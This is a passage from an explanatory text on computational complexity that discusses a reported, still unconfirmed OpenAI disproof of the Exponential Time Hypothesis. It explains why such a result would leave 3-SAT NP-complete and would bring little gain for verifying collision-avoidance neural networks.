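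### If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

Hindustan Times reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had long assumed to be true. The news seemed to bear on the hardness results. OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could start working out what it means. The report mentions no independent confirmation, so the result is still a claim.

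The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the logic puzzle that Katz and colleagues translated into questions about networks. Under it, there is a constant *c* greater than 1 such that the hardest puzzles with *n* variables take at least about *c*^*n* steps by any method. If it is false, then for every such *c*, however close to 1, some method solves even the hardest puzzles in fewer steps.

A disproof would not make NP-complete problems easy. Suppose somebody found a method that took 2^√*n* steps for *n* variables. For 300 variables, it would take about 160,000 steps instead of 2 × 10^90. For 287,000 variables, it would take about 10^161, which is still far too many to run. 3-SAT would remain NP-complete, and it would still be unknown whether any NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time. The record of a run can serve as a proof, so a faster method would shorten the longest proofs that anyone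 needs, but they could still be far too long.

The saving might not carry over to networks. To use a 3-SAT method, a verifier has to translate the network's arithmetic into a 3-SAT formula, which takes many variables for each weight. A collision-avoidance network has about 13,000 parameters. If each added 1,000 variables, the formula would have 13 million, and the imagined method would need about 2^3,600 steps. Splitting each of the network's 300 units into two cases gives at most 2^300 combinations, and Reluplex needed far fewer in practice.
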